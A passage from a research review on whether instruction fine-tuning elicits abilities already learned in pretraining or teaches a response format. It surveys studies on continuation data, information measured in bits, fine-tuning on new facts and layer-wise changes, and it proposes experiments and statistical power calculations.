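| WebR, written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 25.33 | 16.50 | 6.95 | 41.40 |
| WebR, written by GPT-4o mini | 34.36 | 31.10 | 7.57 | 43.79 |

Backtranslation does almost the opposite of the web-text experiment. It adds a request to every example and keeps the human prose, and the resulting model is poor. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the requests for backtranslation and both the requests and the responses for the first WebR dataset, using the same pages, so the large gap in results comes mainly from who wrote the responses. Raw pages also contain menus, advertisements and other clutter, and a guessed request may fit them badly. Human answers written for the purpose do much better, as LIMA and Dolly show.

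The last row can be roughly compared with results from continuation data, because Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on text by GPT-4o mini. Their 300,000 continuations gave 33.28% on Arena-Hard and 36.01% on IFEval. With a third as many examples, WebR scored about two points lower on Arena-Hard but higher on IFEval. The two teams may have scored IFEval differently, but explicit requests seem to help most with strict compliance. The untuned score of 16.26% also suggests that continuations roughly doubled compliance without containing any requests.

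On MT-Bench, instructions seem to add even less. Xie and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. The model scored 5.67 with the original answers, which an older OpenAI model wrote, and 6.56 with answers by GPT-4. When trained instead on 10,000 continuations by GPT-4 Turbo, with no instructions, it scored 6.75.

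## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on a thousand continuations turned Mistral-7B from a poor assistant into a fairly good one. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis see results like this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little to a pretrained model. But the number of examples is a crude measure of how much fine-tuning adds, because examples differ in length and in how much information they give the model, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure it in bits instead.

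### The shortest program for a task

In their definition, a task consists of a distribution of inputs, such as school word problems, and a rule for scoring the answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of a task T at a score of δ is

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

A program that solves 90% of word problems by itself would presumably be very long, since it would have to deal with English as well as arithmetic. A program with access to the weights θ of a pretrained model can be much shorter, because the model does most of the work. Its minimum length is C(T, δ | θ), and the difference

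C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program can get a high score out of a pretrained model.

The length of a program includes its Python script and any data or weights the script loads, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. So a small adapter counts as a short program even if it took hundreds of thousands of training examples to find.

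### Three ways to build a short program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways:

- Compressed data: the program contains some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. It stores the examples in compressed form, using the model's own predictions, at a cost of −log₂ p(text) bits.
- Small adapters: the program contains the weights of a LoRA adapter. At 16 bits per number, the smallest adapter for one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 bits, or about 16 kilobytes.
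- Prompts: the program contains a compressed prompt with a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights alone.

The size of compressed data is the pretraining loss converted to bits, so text to which the model already assigns high probability takes few bits to store. The datasets that helped base models most in Harada and colleagues' experiments therefore also tended to need the fewest bits per token. Hewitt and colleagues' three hand-written rules would also count as a program, and a very short one.

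The length of each working program is only an upper bound on the task's complexity, because a shorter program may exist and no algorithm can find the shortest one in general. The bound can be very loose. Earlier compression methods stored the change that fine-tuning makes to a model at about one bit per weight, which comes to 3 × 10⁹ bits for a model with 3 billion weights. The largest dataset in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' comparison takes 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stores the data and repeats the training is a hundred times shorter than one that stores the weight changes.

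This makes the hypothesis easier to support than to refute. One short program supports it for a given task, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. The researchers also had no good way to estimate C(T, δ), the complexity without a model, so they could not calculate the information a model contains.

### Bits before and after post-training

The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3. The pretrained versions came from the end of the first stage of pretraining. As released, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and the Python script made up much of that length.

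Following precise instructions took more. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers took 15,000 prompts with similar requirements, had a reasoning model answer each one ten times and kept the correct answers. This gave them 37,000 examples. The best scores for Olmo3-7B were:

| Test | Random weights (%) | Pretrained weights (%) | Bits needed with pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 67.6 | 5 × 10⁶ (0.6 megabytes) |
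| IFEval | 26.6 | 68.5 | 2.5 × 10⁷ (3 megabytes) |

Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the model's performance on both tests. The 26.6% score is surprisingly high for a network that started from random weights. Some of IFEval's requirements, such as avoiding commas, are easy to meet without understanding the request. That score makes Llama-3-8B's 36.01% after training on 300,000 continuations less impressive, although the two studies may have scored the test differently.

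Three megabytes is also less than the continuation data contained. Even if each of the 300,000 continuations had only 100 tokens and each token contained one bit, the total would be 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 3.75 megabytes. The continuations contained enough information to teach strict compliance, but that information was about other things. Counting bits puts a limit on how much information fine-tuning can add, but it can't distinguish a response format from a mapping between instructions and responses.

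The program that gave SmolLM3 its best GSM8K score was 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) long, about the size of a full copy of the model's weights. A much shorter program might score as well, but this result is not evidence that the change to the model was superficial.

The researchers then repeated the measurements on the models after post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that developers apply to a pretrained model). SmolLM3's best scores rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The required program size fell much more sharply than the scores rose. Beyond about 10⁴ bits, or a little over a kilobyte, a longer program made hardly any difference.

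Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to reach. They add that the post-training of both model families included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect. Information that a program had to supply before may have moved into the weights. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, which could contain a lot of this information.

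### Scores that keep rising with more data

If fine-tuning only selects a format, performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it often doesn't. They fine-tuned base models on up to 15,000 examples per task and fitted the formula

P = a × D^(1/b)

where P is the score and D is the number of examples. These are the values on the fitted curves for Llama-3-8B:

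| Training data | Test | Score at 100 examples (%) | Score with all examples (%) | Relative gain from doubling the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (7,500) | GSM8K | 36 | 62 | 9.5 |
| Conifer (5,000) | IFEval | 46 | 64 | 6.0 |
| Dolly (15,000) | IFEval | 38 | 49 | 3.3 |

Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, whereas Dolly's are ordinary requests. Like Dolly, the continuation data have few explicit constraints, so slow progress on IFEval is expected.

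The researchers had GPT-4o classify the model's mistakes to see what it learned from the extra examples. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. The drop in reasoning errors doesn't show that the model acquired new reasoning abilities. With worked examples in the prompt, the similar Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.8% of these problems without fine-tuning, so much of the rise to 62% may come from more reliable use of abilities the base model already had.

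Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 word problems. The second copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the first 14.7%. Yet GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second copy's 0.24% of the time. A conversational style can evidently outweigh correctness by a wide margin in such judgments, which makes them misleading.

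Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, objects to the hypothesis on different grounds. A few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat benchmarks, but these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on many reasoning tests. For DeepSeek R1, this stage took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% as many as pretraining, and the share has been growing.

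Even so, Lambert thinks that most of a model's potential comes from pretraining. He compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, around which engineers can make large improvements within a season. The second version of OLMoE Instruct, for example, averaged 48 on benchmarks, up from 35, with almost no change to pretraining. Lambert expects this elicitation view to hold only for light post-training. The web-text experiment uses about the lightest post-training possible, so his objection to the hypothesis barely applies to it.

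Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't require performance to level off. Their definition includes the score δ, and a higher score may require a longer program. Olmo3-32B, for instance, reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs hardly improved the score. Both sides can be right about their data, because a little information can produce most of the performance while the remaining gains require much more.

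The reply resolves the apparent contradiction, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score must be, so no single measurement could prove them wrong. They also count a new reasoning procedure as superficial if it fits into a few kilobytes, although such a procedure is not what Zhou and colleagues meant by a format.

### Changing only the output layer

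Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where a change takes place. At each position, a language model computes a vector h that represents the text so far. Its output layer, a matrix W, turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary:

scores = W h

They froze everything that produces h and trained only an addition to W, so that the base model's predictions came as close as possible to those of its chat version. Any improvement must then come from a different use of internal states that the base model already had. These are their results for Llama-2-7B:

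| Version | GSM8K (%) | Truthful and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.7 | 34 |
| Untuned, with the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 41 |
| Tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 42 |
| New output layer only | 14.0 | 66 |
| Meta's chat version | 23.0 | 68 |

The new output layer also removed the model's unsafe answers to dangerous requests. It recovered 58% of chat tuning's gain on the word problems and 78% of its gain on truthfulness, averaged over Llama-2's 7B and 13B models. It matched the chat model almost perfectly on about the first ten tokens of an answer and less well after that.

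When asked for the total price of some pastries, the untuned model added the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The chat model got the right answer. The different opening had led the model to the right method, as in the other arithmetic examples, but the addition still depended on the layers that Chen and colleagues had not changed.

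They conclude that tuning is partly superficial, with reasoning as the main exception. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit superficial changes to that layer. The length is easy to check for Llama-2-7B, whose output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which take up 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. By comparison, the URIAL prompt has about a thousand tokens.

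The objection shows that the output layer is a poor measure of how much information tuning adds. It doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' finding that the base model's internal states already contained enough information to choose between answering and refusing, and to set up a word problem properly. But the new layer could have learned a good deal about which words to produce from which states, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the instruction-response mapping the base model was using before tuning.

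### Training on answers the model disagrees with

Another way to separate knowledge from form is to make the training answers agree or disagree with what the base model believes. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, did this with multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law. They first gave the base model a few worked examples and recorded its answer to each question. From the results, they built three training sets of equal size:

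- Agreement: questions that the model had answered correctly, with the correct answers.
- Correction: questions that the model had got wrong, with the correct answers.
- Confirmation: the same questions as in the correction set, with the model's own wrong answers.

Each set also included an equal number of general instructions answered by GPT-4. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2 on these sets.

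The models trained on the agreement set did best, beating those trained on the correction set by 11 to 15 points on average. Training on wrong answers the model already gave (the confirmation set) worked better than training on the right ones (the correction set). The advantage was 5.3 points on questions from the same source, 9.8 on other questions about the same field and 7.0 on other fields, and it appeared in 45 of the 48 comparisons. For example, after training on history questions, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on a separate history test with the confirmation set and 29.4% with the correction set.

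Ren, Cao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly connects requests to knowledge the model already has. The model can't have learned anything true about the world from the wrong answers, so something else must have helped, which is consistent with elicitation.

However, training on the correction set may harm the model for a reason that has little to do with new facts. The set contains only questions on which the model's first choice is wrong, so the model can lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice, which would lower its score on any test. Some of the resulting scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

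Two further results are consistent with this concern. When GPT-3.5 added the necessary background to each question in the correction set, average scores across three models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%, perhaps because the background made clear why the answer was right. The best training set was usually a mixture of corrections and confirmations, so training did not consistently reward either trusting or distrusting the first choice. Across 96 fine-tuned models, those whose answers had changed least from the base model's tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak and not significant for Llama-2-7B.

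### What happens when fine-tuning adds facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured more carefully what a base model knew before fine-tuning. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of factual questions, each 170 times, using ten different prompts. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions, and sorted the rest by how reliably the model answered.

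They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned these facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. Once it did learn them, it got worse at answering other questions. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. A model that had learned a set of only known facts would score 44.2%, compared with 28.6% for a set of only unknown facts. The damage extended to kinds of questions that were not in the training data. For example, training on where places are located could make the model worse at answering who founded a company.

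A second experiment used training sets of equal size, each with facts of one kind. The last column shows how well the model still answered the questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning:

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at the best stopping point (%) | Accuracy after learning the whole set (%) | Reliable facts, after learning the whole set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
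| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never answered correctly | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Training a model on unknown facts until it had learned them nearly halved its accuracy on facts it had already known well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study that may explain this loss, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. This resembles a reweighting factor that has become too large for particular responses.

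Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the harm. When half the facts were unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That accuracy did not change when training continued, but without the replacement it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

These results are relevant to GPT-4 Turbo's continuations, which must contain many names and details that the base model had never seen. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped at the best point, which came after five to ten passes through the data. Xie and colleagues made only three passes, which may be why knowledge scores hardly changed.

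All the training sets had the same format, yet the first two rows of the table show that the model learned more from facts it was unsure of than from facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore accept that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining but reject the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style or format. The difference is only about three points, and it comes from short factual answers by a single model.

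Fine-tuning can add facts under better conditions. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining. Training the base model on the events raised its score on direct questions from 8% to 65%, but it scored only 37% on questions that combined an event with another fact. Training the model first on multi-step questions about older facts raised these scores to 81% and 55%. A hundred facts are a tiny addition to what a model learns in pretraining, so this result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' claim that models acquire their knowledge "almost entirely" during pretraining.

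### Pretraining and fine-tuning at different scales

A large tuned model has both more pretraining and more capacity to learn from fine-tuning than a small one, which makes the two hard to compare. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) separates them by combining the predictions of three models:

log p(y | x) = log p_large base(y | x) + log p_small tuned(y | x) − log p_small base(y | x) − log Z(x)

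The difference between the small tuned model and the small base model represents what fine-tuning changed, and the formula adds this difference to the large base model. The formula has the same form as the reweighting formula for response tuning, except that the factor can depend on the request as well as the response.

This combination achieved most of the factual accuracy gained by fine-tuning the large model directly. A larger base model mainly made answers more accurate, while a larger fine-tuned model mainly made them more helpful. So factual accuracy depends mainly on the scale of pretraining, and what a small model learns from fine-tuning is enough to get a large model to state facts it learned in pretraining.

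Chen and colleagues also transferred changes in token choice from a smaller model to a larger one. But as with nudging, the small tuned model may supply part of the instruction-response mapping along with the format. Fine-tuning the small model on continuation data instead would avoid this problem.

### Where fine-tuning changes the network

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared each layer of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2. They measured how closely the two versions matched in which texts they represented as similar, with 1 meaning identical patterns. In the largest model, this score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. The weights also changed most near the output.

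A second experiment complicates this apparent evidence that the change is superficial. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-7B for word problems, varying which layers had adapters. Accuracy was 37.5% with adapters in the middle layers, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. Training only the top fifth or the bottom fifth worked less well.

The layers that change most are therefore not the most useful ones to train. Since the last layers turn internal states into word predictions, any change in the kind of text a model writes must show up there, even if it starts much earlier. Laubrock also traced the effect of tuning to early layers in two models. But solving word problems is a narrow test, and other layers may be better for learning to answer open requests.

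*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* shows more clearly what the internal states contain before tuning. In its tests of how OLMo 2 follows objects through a story, instruction tuning improved explicit answers but not implicit tracking. The implicit test was much like Hewitt and colleagues' response-ranking test. The model only had to give the right location a higher probability than a wrong one, without writing an answer.

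By this measure, even a base model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people. Models also did well with made-up words and objects that did not belong in the scene, so their answers weren't based only on where such things usually are. Ranking a given answer is easier than producing one, so scores on the two tests are hard to compare directly. Scores on the same test can still be compared before and after tuning.

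## Experiments that would separate elicitation from format learning

The experiments so far changed several things about the training text at once. The table below lists what each training set contained and whether base models trained on it began to follow instructions. "Suitable answers" are texts that someone wrote to answer a request, and "one task" marks sets that cover a single kind of request.

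| Training set | Instructions | Suitable answers | Model-written prose | Proper endings | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's pairs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LIMA's responses alone | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alpaca's responses alone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maths problems with solutions | One task | One task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guessed requests with raw web pages | Yes | Roughly | No | Varied | Weak |
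| GPT-4 Turbo's continuations | Almost none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| News rewritten by GPT-4o | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untouched articles | Almost none | No | No | Late or missing | No |
| Chess games | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Base models can evidently learn to follow instructions from fine-tuning data that contains no instructions, since response tuning works, and no model-written prose, since people wrote LIMA's answers. Proper endings are the closest thing to a common factor among the datasets that work, but chess games also have them, and fine-tuning on chess games did not help.

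The last four rows matter most for continuation data, because those texts contain neither requests nor answers. Base models learned to follow instructions from both model-written sets but from neither human-written set. However, the model-written texts also had tidier prose, ended earlier and came from an instruction-tuned model, and no row tests one of these differences separately from the others.

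The control in the web-text experiment may have differed in yet another way. Xie and colleagues cut each article between one quarter and three quarters of the way through, so the rest of a 2,000-word article was 500 to 1,500 words long. Their published training command sets no maximum length, so the software's default applies. If that default truncated long texts, the model never saw an end-of-text token after them.

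### Eight proposals and their predictions

Elicitation is a claim about the base model and format learning is a claim about the training, so separating them requires varying each while keeping the other fixed. The first seven experiments below vary the training, and the eighth varies the base model.

The table gives the predictions of three accounts. In the first, continuations teach a response format and pretraining supplies everything else. In the second, they pass on the habits of an instruction-tuned teacher. In the third, they create the mapping from instructions to responses, which would contradict elicitation. "Gain" means better instruction following than the untuned model.

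| Experiment | Response format | Teacher's habits | New mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No training, only a stopping rule and a repetition penalty | Much of the gain | Little gain | No gain |
| 2. Human text with true endings | Clear gain | No gain | Endings make no difference |
| 3. The base model's own continuations, selected for form | Clear gain | No gain | No gain |
| 4. Continuations by a strong model without instruction tuning | Clear gain | No gain | Little gain |
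| 5. GPT-4-class continuations in the source's register, without lists | Similar gain, plainer answers | Smaller gain | Similar gain |
| 6. Continuations shuffled among articles | Most of the gain | Most of the gain | No gain |
| 7. Continuations with false facts | Similar gain | Similar gain | Similar gain |
| 8. A base model pretrained without question-and-answer text | Gain only if other text taught the mapping | Gain only if other text taught the mapping | Full gain |

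Unlike all three, a measurement artefact would raise judges' scores after training on model-written text but leave measures that do not use a judge near the untuned model's level.

All eight experiments need the same starting conditions, which the original study lacked. Xie and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with the chat template of another model, Zephyr, and Llama-2-7B with a template that puts a sample exchange before the question. The template may therefore partly explain Llama-2-7B's smaller gain.

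The effect also varied between base models, and nobody has explained why. After fine-tuning on ten thousand continuations by Claude 3 models, Mistral-7B scored between 6.45 and 6.87 on MT-Bench. Llama-3-8B scored 5.51, 5.56 and 6.16 after fine-tuning on the same data, compared with 5.5 without any fine-tuning. A new study should first repeat the original comparison on at least two base models, one of them with a public corpus. Each model should answer at temperature 0 in two layouts, a chat template and a plain one without special tokens.

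### Stopping rules and true endings

Hewitt and colleagues have largely run the first experiment. When they removed the fixed changes to fifteen tokens and kept only the stopping rule and repetition penalty, Llama-2-7B's win rate still rose 13.9 points to 16.3%, compared with a gain of 22 points from all three rules. That win rate is above the level of about 10% that they treat as typical of models that give reasonable responses.

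The remaining experiment is to apply the two rules, a stopping rule and a repetition penalty, to the models in the web-text experiment. The most informative model to test would be the Mistral-7B that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on untouched articles, which scored 3.57. If it came close to 7.29 with both rules, GPT-4 Turbo's prose would have helped mainly by teaching the model to finish. The penalty should apply only to words in the response, not also to those in the request, as it does in Hewitt and colleagues' code.

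The second experiment needs four training sets built from the same openings:

- the human second half of the article, with its real ending and the end-of-text token
- the same text without its last paragraph and without the token
- GPT-4 Turbo's continuation, with its ending and the token
- the same continuation without its last paragraph and without the token

Researchers would choose articles short enough to fit in full and match the lengths of the human and machine-written texts. The design would then separate the effect of the author from the effect of the ending. A fifth set could place the token at a random point in human text. If that worked as well as a true ending, the model would only need to learn to stop, without recognizing where a text is complete.

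If fine-tuning on short human-written articles with their original endings worked as well as fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations, the teacher model's habits could not be essential. A failure would be less conclusive, because web prose is also messier than GPT-4 Turbo's. Testing edited human prose, such as encyclopedia entries, would help show whether the messiness or the human authorship caused the failure.

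### Changing who writes the continuation

In the third experiment, the base model writes its own training data. If it samples continuations at temperature 1, the training should do nothing on average. For an opening x and all possible continuations y,

Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇ p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no such direction. Individual samples push the weights in different directions and the pushes cancel out.

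This makes raw samples a good control. The test itself would use only continuations that end within about 500 tokens and repeat no long phrase. This filter multiplies each continuation's probability by 1 or 0 depending on its form, which is close to the reweighting formula for response tuning. It adds nothing that the base model could not already write, so a clear gain over the control would be strong evidence for elicitation through format.

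A second version could lower the sampling temperature without selecting any texts. The more predictable text might be enough to make the student less likely to sample a bad token. If this were the only version that worked, low entropy would be a better explanation than proper endings.

The fourth experiment uses a stronger teacher without instruction tuning. Llama-3-70B and its Instruct version would make a good pair because they have the same size and pretraining. Both would continue the same articles, and the researchers would filter both sets of continuations for length, endings and repetition. Any remaining difference between the students trained on the two sets would come from the teacher's instruction tuning.

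The existing results cannot replace this comparison because every teacher in the web-text experiment was instruction-tuned. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on continuations written by its own chat version. Running the third experiment on the same model would supply the missing base teacher, which would differ from the chat teacher only in tuning.

A recent base model may have learned to write like a chatbot from transcripts on the web. Using a teacher model whose training data ends before late 2022 would reduce this problem, but its prose would be weaker.

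The fifth experiment keeps a GPT-4-class teacher and changes its prompt. One prompt would ask it to keep the source's register and avoid lists, headings and closing summaries. Another would ask for a helpful assistant's style. A third condition would have no prompt, as in the original experiment. Xie and colleagues gave the Claude teachers a system prompt, but it only instructed them to continue the text directly without repeating it.

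Before training, the researchers would have to check that the prompt worked, for example by counting lists and asking readers to tell the continuations from the originals. The teacher model may avoid lists as instructed and still explain more than the original author would. The experiment could therefore rule out lists and headings as the cause, but not every other difference between the model's text and human writing.

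An and colleagues' experiment with rewritten news tested only an assistant's style. Repeating it with a request to keep the newspaper's tone would take little work, because the original used only 1,000 passages. If the student learns format, its answers should again look like its training data.

### Breaking the link between the two halves

A continuation depends on the opening before it. Base models might learn from this that their output should respond to what the user has written. In the sixth experiment, researchers give each opening the continuation of another article, so the loss becomes

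−log p(continuation of article j | opening of article i)

The texts keep their style, length and endings, but the opening no longer helps predict what follows. The articles should be cut between sentences so that the student doesn't also learn to stop mid-sentence.

If the student trained on the shuffled data still followed instructions, the link between the halves would be unnecessary. If it did not, the link could have taught the model something useful, or the shuffled data could have taught it to ignore its input. The second explanation is a real possibility, since base models did worse with mismatched requests and answers in the prompt than with no examples at all.

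A third condition resolves this by training on the same continuations with no opening, which amounts to response tuning on web text. If matched continuations and continuations without openings work equally well while shuffled ones fail, then the harm from shuffling would come from learning to ignore the input, and the link between opening and continuation would have contributed nothing. This result would also support the idea that chess failed because the players' ratings do so little to predict the moves.

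Nobody seems to have published either this experiment or the one with the base model's own continuations.

### False facts and a different pretraining corpus

In the seventh experiment, a program or a language model replaces names, dates and numbers in the continuations with false ones of the same type, leaving the other wording unchanged. One version contradicts facts the base model has learned, such as the capital of Italy. Another changes only details the model could not have learned, such as the name of a local councillor.

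All three accounts in the table predict that the model would still follow instructions. The experiment instead tests whether the continuations help by supplying content. If they do, false content should make the answers much worse on unrelated subjects. If facts come from pretraining, three passes through the data should do little harm, especially where the false details concern people who don't appear in the model's pretraining data.

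TruthfulQA would be a particularly useful test, because fine-tuning on the original continuations raised scores on it. If fine-tuning on false continuations raised scores as much, the gain would have to come from a more careful style of writing. If scores fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because training a model on text that contradicts what it learned in pretraining may make it less likely to choose the answer it originally ranked first.

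The eighth experiment changes the base model. Researchers could remove forum threads, lists of questions, how-to pages and chatbot transcripts from a corpus, then pretrain a small model on the rest. They would pretrain a control model on the same corpus with an equal number of tokens removed at random, then fine-tune both models on the same continuations.

*FineInstructions* (2026) contains results in the opposite direction, from models pretrained on the same texts in different forms. A judge scored their answers on MT-Bench-101, a test of conversations with several turns:

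| Form of the pretraining text | Smaller corpus (23 billion tokens) | Larger corpus (300 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Text with Cheng and colleagues' added requests and answers | 2.4 | – |
| Questions and answers | – | 3.4 |
| *FineInstructions*' instruction-answer pairs | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, after a judge removed poor ones | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Adding requests helped clearly in the smaller corpus and much less in the larger one, although the two corpora also differ in content. Plain text did slightly better than questions and answers. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on the selected instruction pairs beat the plain-text model 63.6% of the time and the question-and-answer model 76.1% of the time. Question-and-answer text therefore doesn't necessarily prepare a model well for open requests. But adding such text to a corpus cannot show whether a model could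 handle open requests without any.

Fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints is cheaper than training many models from scratch. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned OLMo from different points in its pretraining. At early checkpoints, matching the prompt format to the fine-tuning data was crucial, which the paper interprets as a sign that the ability to follow instructions had not yet developed. Researchers could fine-tune each checkpoint on the same continuations and measure how well it ranks responses before tuning. If fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, it should improve instruction following only at checkpoints that already rank responses well. If fine-tuning creates the ability, early checkpoints should improve too, unless they are too weak to learn from so little data.

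Researchers could also use the same continuations to train talkie and its modern twin, which talkie-lm released for such comparisons. However, the old books talkie was trained on also contain some questions and answers. Researchers would also need to choose test questions carefully, because Levine and colleagues found that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models.

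### What to measure

A single score would hide most of what these experiments could reveal. An and colleagues' raters had to reject any answer with repeated statements or unrelated content. A base model that gave a good recipe and then invented a reader's comment would fail, as would one that never gave a recipe. The 5% acceptance rate for untuned Llama-3.1-8B therefore reflects at least two kinds of failure.

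Six measures would keep them apart:

- Answering: the share of outputs whose first 50 tokens begin to answer the request, according to raters who do not know which model wrote them.
- Stopping: the share of outputs that end before the length limit, along with the share that end when the answer is complete.
- Response ranking: how much the request raises the probability of the right response compared with a wrong one, before and after training.
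- Strict compliance: the IFEval score, with a measured floor.
- Factual accuracy: the share of correct answers in any format.
- Quality: a judge's preference, after controls for length and style.

The wrong responses in the ranking test should be on the same subject as the right ones. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a history of tiramisu is harder to rule out than a paragraph on tax law. If fine-tuning improved ranking on these pairs, it would have taught part of the mapping. If it improved the model's answers but not its ranking, elicitation would be the better explanation.

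The IFEval floor that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured with random weights may not suit other models and training methods, but a separate floor can be measured for each model from its own answers. The checking program scores the answers twice, first against the requirements of their own prompts and then against those of other, randomly chosen prompts. If a model scored 36% on the first test and 25% on the second, only 11 points would depend on what the prompts asked for. A response format that is the same for every prompt cannot raise this difference by much, but a better mapping from instructions to responses should.

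Tests of factual knowledge also need to avoid penalizing a model for the format of its answers. Kung and Peng found that T0, an instruction-tuned model, did worse on classification tasks than random guessing among the permitted answers, and only 64% of its outputs were in the right format. A fairer test would accept the correct fact anywhere in the output, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to several answers instead of having it write one.

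The judge that scores quality should come from a different model family than the teacher. Before grading, another model could rewrite all the answers in one neutral style without changing their content. The judge should also grade a version of the untuned model's output that is cut off after the first complete answer.

### How many prompts and training runs

With a score of p on n prompts, the standard error is

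√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 36% on 500 prompts, about the size of IFEval, has a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.0 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 6 points.

By this standard, neither Magpie model in the original results (38.56% and 41.18%) scored significantly higher on IFEval than the model trained on continuations (36.01%). Only Meta's Instruct model was clearly better.

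Even 500 prompts would often miss a true difference of 6 points, because chance would push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

This gives about 1,000 prompts for a 6-point difference and 4,000 for a 3-point difference. IFEval has only 541, but programs can check whether responses meet its requirements, so researchers could write more prompts of the same kind. The problem is worse for models trained on old text, because Luo and colleagues kept only the 263 IFEval prompts that suited them. With that many prompts, two independent runs scoring near 20% would have to differ by almost 7 points for the difference to be significant. Luo and colleagues found no significant difference between either version of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, which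 is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt is more efficient because prompts on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise. If two models disagree on 100 of the 500 prompts, with one succeeding alone on 60 and the other on 40, the difference is 4 points. Its standard error is about √100 / 500, or 2 points, so the difference is barely significant.

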